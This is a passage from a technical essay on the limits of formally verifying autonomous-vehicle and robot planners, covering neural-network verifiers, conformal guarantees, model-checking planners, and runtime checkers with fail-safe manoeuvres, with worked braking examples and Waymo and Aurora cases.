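A richer specification language doesn't solve this. Temporal logic can express requirements such as "always" and "eventually", but Manganaris and colleagues explain that it needs a function that determines which basic facts are true in each situation. For a robot on a map of an office, the function only has to look up the robot's room, but for a car in a street it would have to recognise pedestrians, which would require a perception system with errors of its own.

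Standard lists of manoeuvres help only a little. NVIDIA defined 15 driving decisions for labelling Alpamayo's training data. The definition of following a vehicle calls for "a safe time gap" but gives no number. The definition of stopping at signs and lights says a car may have to yield to avoid a collision even when it has the right of way. A solver cannot apply these definitions the way people can. Plans written in words have the same problem. For example, "Put the knife in the box" may be a good plan if the box is for tools but a terrible one if it is for toys.

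Alpamayo's written explanation can also be inconsistent with the path it plans, so even a proof that it always writes "yield to the pedestrian" when it should would not show that the car yields. NVIDIA used further training to make the two more consistent and reports an improvement of 37% on its own measure.

Waiting for better tools is a reasonable way to handle attention layers, but not to make a whole driving model verifiable, because faster solvers can't supply the missing requirement or a model of how other drivers will react.

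### Verifying only part of the model

A supporter of verification could reply that the tools are improving quickly, as Vibecheck's development suggests, and that nobody has to verify all 34 billion parameters at once. An engineer could record one scene, fix the backbone's values for that scene, and verify only the action expert over a range of random draws.

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a stop line 30 m ahead. The requirement could be that the planned distance stays below 30 m. For a car moving forwards, this distance is a linear function of only the initial speed and the 64 accelerations, so the requirement is easy to encode as an output constraint in the query. A proof would show that no draw in the range produces a path across the line, whereas a test of a thousand draws would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a million.

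The proof would cover only one recorded scene and one explanation. In the next frame, almost every pixel is slightly different, and so are the backbone's values. To cover nearby scenes, the engineer would need a range for each of these many values. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that every layer of the action expert reads stored values from the matching layer of the backbone, so the two parts have no narrow connection where the model could be divided.

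A query about only the last layer would be much smaller, but its inputs would be internal values with no known physical meaning. Input ranges taken from recorded drives may leave out values that occur on other roads. Wider ranges include combinations of values that the backbone never produces, and these can cause false alarms.

The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, already works this way. A language model called Sentence-BERT converts each sentence into numbers, and a classifier with 128 ReLUs uses them to label the sentence. One version detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. For each test sentence, the benchmark includes the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains the points for a set of generated rewordings. The verifier checks whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 queries and found counterexamples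 to the other 662.

These proofs cover the classifier but not Sentence-BERT. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and some counterexamples may be points that no sentence produces. The designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters for larger language systems. Such a filter could screen instructions before they reach a robot's planner, but the proof would not cover the plan the robot makes from an accepted instruction.

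### What current guarantees apply to

Some researchers aim to verify large language models directly. *ZonoGPT* (2026), by the developers of NeuralSAT and cited by Ladner and colleagues, works towards representing sets of values inside large GPT models. Direct verification would prove that the network itself meets a requirement, but someone would still have to write that requirement.

Other methods give a statistical guarantee. The verification tools NNV and n2v each have a mode based on conformal prediction, which can handle larger networks than their proof methods. In its basic form, conformal prediction requires only a list of past errors. Suppose an engineer runs a planner on 999 test scenes and measures how far each path strays from a good driver's. The error on the next scene will then be no larger than the 990th smallest of these errors, with a probability of at least 99%.

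This guarantee holds for a model of any size, including one that uses random draws. But the next scene has to come from the same mix of conditions as the test scenes, so a guarantee based on summer scenes doesn't apply in snow. A 1% failure rate is also far too high for a car that makes a new plan several times a second. The guarantee limits only the distance from a good driver's path, and a plan within that distance can still lead to a collision.

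When a language model writes a plan in words, an engineer can translate it into a formal plan and check that. For example, the office robot must never enter the conference room while it is occupied. If the language model writes "visit the first office, then cut through the conference room to the second", a translator could turn this into a list of three rooms. A model checker, a program that compares possible behaviour with a temporal-logic requirement, would reject the list if the conference room is occupied. But if the translator leaves out the conference room, the list passes and the robot still enters the occupied room. The check also has to be repeated for each new plan.

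## Planners that search or optimise, and checks on each finished plan

Many planners are hand-written programs that search for a plan or optimise one, so they contain no neural network for Reluplex to check. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025) reviews the common kinds. A* searches a graph of positions, always extending the path with the smallest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. Rapidly-exploring random trees (RRT) grow a tree of paths by adding random points that can be joined to the tree without crossing an obstacle. Model predictive control uses equations of motion to optimise the vehicle's controls over a short horizon, then repeats the calculation as the vehicle moves.

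These planners can still fail. Pek and Althoff explain in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* that RRT may not find a path in time and that graph searches can miss a narrow escape route in an emergency. Optimisers can get stuck on a plan that no small change improves, even when a very different plan would be better.

### When a network supplies one ingredient

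A hand-written planner may get one of its inputs from a trained network, such as the cost of crossing each part of a map, a prediction of where other vehicles will go, or a first guess for the optimiser to improve. A Reluplex-type tool may be able to check that network, but this establishes little about the finished plan.

Suppose a verifier proves that a cost network assigns a cost of 100 to every grid cell with an obstacle and 1 to every free cell. If the only free route is 150 cells longer than a route through one obstacle, the planner chooses the route through the obstacle because its total cost is lower. The proof about the network is correct, but it doesn't cover how the planner uses the costs.

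A verifier could prove that a prediction network's predicted speed is always between 0 and 40 m/s, but not that the other driver will do what the network predicts. Verifying a network that supplies the optimiser's first guess is even less useful. If the planner tests the finished path against the obstacles, a bad guess may waste time or lead to a poor path, but it can't make an unsafe path pass the test. Without that test, a proof about the guess doesn't show that the finished path is safe, because the optimiser changes the guess.

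### A model checker that finds the plan

In *Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2023), Chandler, Miller and colleagues used model checking to produce the plan itself. Their small wheeled robot drives straight until its laser scanner detects an obstacle. It must then choose a sequence of three actions: drive straight, turn left 90 degrees or turn right 90 degrees.

1. The program has 15 states, s₀ to s₁₄, which represent places the robot could reach with a few actions.
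2. Some states carry the fixed label "horizon", meaning that a plan may end there and the robot may go back to driving straight.
3. After each new obstacle, the program labels a horizon state "safe" if no laser point lies in the area the robot would need to cross to reach it.
4. The program then checks the property □¬(safe ∧ horizon), which means that no reachable state is ever both safe and horizon. It uses depth-first search, following one sequence of actions to its end before backing up to try another.

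The robot gets a plan only if this property is false, because any violation is a usable plan. In one trial near a dead end, the program found the plan "right, straight, right" in 9.22 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer. In another, with less than half a metre of room on either side of the robot, the program chose two left turns in 10.87 milliseconds. An earlier system built around Spin, a general-purpose model checker, took about three seconds per plan, nearly all of it spent compiling the model.

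Searching 15 states is easy. The result depends mostly on whether the labels are right, and the program doesn't test all of them. When the robot is boxed in, the program treats the space behind it as free because the robot has just come from there. That is reasonable in an empty room, but not if someone has walked up behind it.

The 2025 version by Chandler and colleagues requires every state along the plan to be safe, not only the last. They ran the robot in a dead end 45 times with this planner and 45 times with a simple controller that reacts to one obstacle at a time. The planner had no collisions and the simple controller had three. This is weak evidence, because if the two methods were equally safe, the simple controller would still have all three collisions about one time in eight. In two longer comparisons, each with five minutes of driving per method, the simple controller collided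 four and six times and the planner never did. Planning in the dead end took between 5.58 and 18.76 milliseconds. The plans are safe only if nothing moves, the turns are accurate enough and the laser's errors stay within a known limit. The method only avoids obstacles and does not guide the robot to a destination.

### Proofs about hand-written planners

Theorem provers can cover all situations in advance, as in the proof for the aircraft system's lookup table. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes a proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera that a ground robot never hits fixed or moving obstacles. A later version allows for imperfect sensors, also proves that the robot makes progress, and generates monitors from the proved model to deal with differences between the model and reality. But according to Pek and Althoff, such proofs usually need manual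 work, and the formulas often have to change for each new scenario.

Pek and Althoff use optimisation to plan emergency manoeuvres for a car. They make the problem convex by using linear equations of motion and planning steering and speed separately. Convexity ensures that the solver can't get stuck on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall. However, these simplifications can produce a path that the car cannot drive when hard steering and hard braking interact, so Pek and Althoff keep to simple evasive manoeuvres.

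Each manoeuvre has to end in an "invariably safe" state, from which the car can avoid collisions indefinitely. Pek and Althoff tested the method on a BMW 7 Series, including with random steering and acceleration in place of a planner's output. The guarantee assumes that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the sensors' field of view, and that other road users obey the traffic rules.

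### Testing each plan before the car follows it

An emergency manoeuvre with a guarantee makes it possible to use a planner that has none. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, place a runtime check between the planner and the controller. This is a separate program that tests each plan during driving and replaces it if it fails. The cycle has four steps:

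1. Compute every place that each road user could occupy at each moment over a short horizon. In their tests, vehicles can accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s² and pedestrians at up to 0.6 m/s². Vehicles may not reverse or change into a lane with the opposite driving direction.
2. Take the first part of the planner's path and attach a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop.
3. Compute the area the car itself could occupy along this combined path, allowing for sensor noise and control errors. Accept the path if, at every time t up to the horizon, O_car(t) ∩ O_others(t) = ∅, meaning that the two areas never overlap.
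4. If the path passes, store its fail-safe manoeuvre and follow the first part. If it fails, and no other plan passes in time, carry out the manoeuvre stored in the previous cycle.

Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, had already used the no-overlap condition in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains why short checks can protect a long journey. The car starts with a verified manoeuvre, and each accepted plan comes with the next verified manoeuvre, so the car always has one available. Learned certificates also reduce a long guarantee to short checks, but their proof is finished before the car drives.

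Suppose a car follows a lorry, both at 20 m/s, with a gap of 30 m. The lorry can brake at 8 m/s². The car's fail-safe manoeuvre is to brake at 6 m/s², and the car's brakes take half a second to respond. The planner makes a new proposal every half second, and in this example it proposes holding the current speed until the next one.

- If the lorry brakes at once, it stops in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m. Its rear would then be 55 m ahead of the car's present position.
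- The car would cover 10 m under the plan, 10 m before the brakes respond and 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 m while braking, or 53.3 m in total.

The car would stop 1.7 m behind the lorry. This is the smallest gap at any point, because the car is never slower than the lorry, so the checker accepts the plan. If the plan held the speed for a full second before the next check, the car would need 63.3 m to stop, and the checker would reject the plan.

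Suppose the lorry does brake at once. Half a second later it is travelling at 16 m/s and the gap is 29 m. The lorry needs another 16 m to stop, so its rear will end up 45 m ahead of the car's current position. A new plan to hold the car's speed for another half second would require 53.3 m, so the checker rejects it. The car follows the stored manoeuvre instead, which needs 43.3 m, and stops 1.7 m behind the lorry, as calculated in the previous cycle.

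Gentler braking would be more comfortable but would require a larger gap. At 3 m/s², the car in this example would need a gap of about 62 m for the plan to pass the check. *Tackling Occlusions* describes the same trade-off: a gentle manoeuvre takes longer, so the checker has to predict further ahead, the areas that other road users might occupy grow, and more plans fail.

A checker must also compromise in what it assumes about other drivers. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) points out that if every other driver in dense traffic were trying to hit the car, it would probably have a collision every few seconds. A checker that assumed this would let the car do almost nothing. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* aims instead for "legal safety", which means the car never causes an accident, whatever other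 road users do within the traffic rules.

Even assuming that road users obey the rules can be too optimistic. Under the limit of 0.6 m/s², a standing pedestrian would need 2.3 seconds to reach a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, and a child running into the road reaches that speed much sooner. Pek and colleagues drop an assumption for any road user who breaks it, but the car is already following a plan that was accepted under the old assumption.

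### The checker, the switch and the fallback

Because the checker needs only the finished path and the detected obstacles, developers can change the planner without repeating any proof. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the same kind of check to decisions by a language model, which no current tool could verify directly. Pek and colleagues argue that their checker is easier to certify than a planner, since the prototype modules have only a few thousand lines of code. But several properties of the checker still have to be proved.

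The checker must be sound. The areas it computes must include everywhere other road users could go under the stated assumptions, and its code must implement the mathematics correctly. The checker must also finish in time, or the system must treat a late answer as a rejection.

The switch to the fallback has to work when other parts fail. Pek and colleagues store the last verified manoeuvre in redundant memory, so the car can carry it out even if the computer running the checker breaks down. The switch must also not return control to the planner until a new plan has passed the check.

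The car must be able to follow the fallback plan from the state it will be in when the plan takes over, on the road surface it will meet. The plan must also end somewhere safe. Stopping is not always enough, because a car that stops on a level crossing to avoid a collision may be hit by a train.

All three parts rely on the same perception system. In the lorry example, suppose the sensors report a gap of 30 m but the true gap is 27 m. The checker accepts the plan and the lorry brakes. The car starts its stored manoeuvre on time, but the lorry's rear comes to rest at 52 m instead of 55 m, and the car hits it at 4 m/s. This happens even though the checker calculated correctly, the switch worked and the brakes performed as specified.

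An engineer can allow for a measurement error with a known limit. If the checker used the smallest possible gap, 27 m, it would reject the plan and the car would drop back. This doesn't help if the perception system misses a pedestrian altogether, because the checker computes no area for that person. The checker can assume that a road user is just out of the sensors' view, but assuming one everywhere in view would stop the car.

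### Runtime checks under time pressure

The simulated Turtlebot of Yang and colleagues lacks one of these proofs. When the verifier cannot rule out a collision, a backup controller takes over and drives the robot anticlockwise around the obstacle at a set distance. Yang and colleagues assume that this controller is safe but do not prove it, and they acknowledge that it could take the robot to a state from which the network cannot recover.

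The switch also comes too late to give a general guarantee. It happens when the network might cause a collision within the horizon, and there is no proof that the backup can still avoid the obstacle by then. In the lorry example, by contrast, the checker tests the fallback before the car commits to the plan.

Looking further ahead gives the backup more room, but the computation takes longer and the overestimate grows. The backup was in control for 27% of the journey with 10 verification steps and 32% with 30. The reported times imply that the journey took about 78 seconds with 10 steps and 89 with 30. The check ran every 0.2 seconds, and the verifier's more precise settings were too slow for that even with 10 steps.

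In *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, Fan, He and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this bottleneck by training a network to imitate the reachable-set computation of the verification tool NNV. For a single car, the network took about 0.1 seconds per step, compared with 10.3 seconds for NNV. Five steps would still take about half a second, which is longer than the 0.2 seconds between the car's decisions in their demonstration.

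The speed-up removes the guarantee, because the network can leave out positions that the car could reach. On average, the network's area covered 98.6% of NNV's after one step and 95.1% after five. If the missing 5% were all at the front of a 10 m range, the car could be half a metre further ahead than the checker allows for.

In two sets of 100 simulated cases, the network and NNV always gave the same verdict on whether the situation was safe. But a network that was wrong 1% of the time would still have about a 13% chance of matching NNV in all 200 cases. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the missing area could lead to occasional errors.

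One could try to restore the guarantee by proving a bound on the network's error and enlarging its output by that bound. Having only 16 inputs makes the proof easier, but the network's eight attention blocks and the car's non-linear equations of motion, which are part of the requirement, make it harder. Gruber and Althoff's method in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* saves time and remains sound. It first computes a coarse, cautious answer, then refines it while time remains. If time runs out, the car may reject a safe plan, but it does not accept an unsafe one.

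### Onboard checks at Waymo and Aurora

The robotaxi company Waymo also checks the output of a learned planner, using a separate onboard layer to verify the paths its generative model produces (*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, 2025). The model also outputs objects and road features in structured form, which Waymo says make this validation possible. A network that maps pixels directly to steering would not give a checker comparable information.

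Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the layer tests every path against physical limits and traffic laws. But it describes the layer as "AI-based", using techniques such as reinforcement learning, and gives no proof or test results for it. If a trained network decides whether a plan passes, that network needs verification too. In the 2025 description, one decoder produces both the car's path and signals for validating it, so an object that perception misses could be absent from both.

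Waymo has a commercial reason to stress such checks. Axios notes in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the standards Waymo recommends favour the company because of its head start over newer rivals. In the same article, Waymo's vice president of onboard software says that pure end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety bar.

Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, builds some traffic rules directly into its system, such as the rule that the vehicle must stop at a red light (Urmson, 2024, *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*). A program can easily test whether a planned path crosses the stop line, provided that perception has identified the light correctly. Urmson calls the approach "Verifiable AI" but presents no formal proof. He says that no simple set of rules can settle whether to move into a small gap in the next lane, so Aurora's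 system learns such decisions by observing expert drivers.
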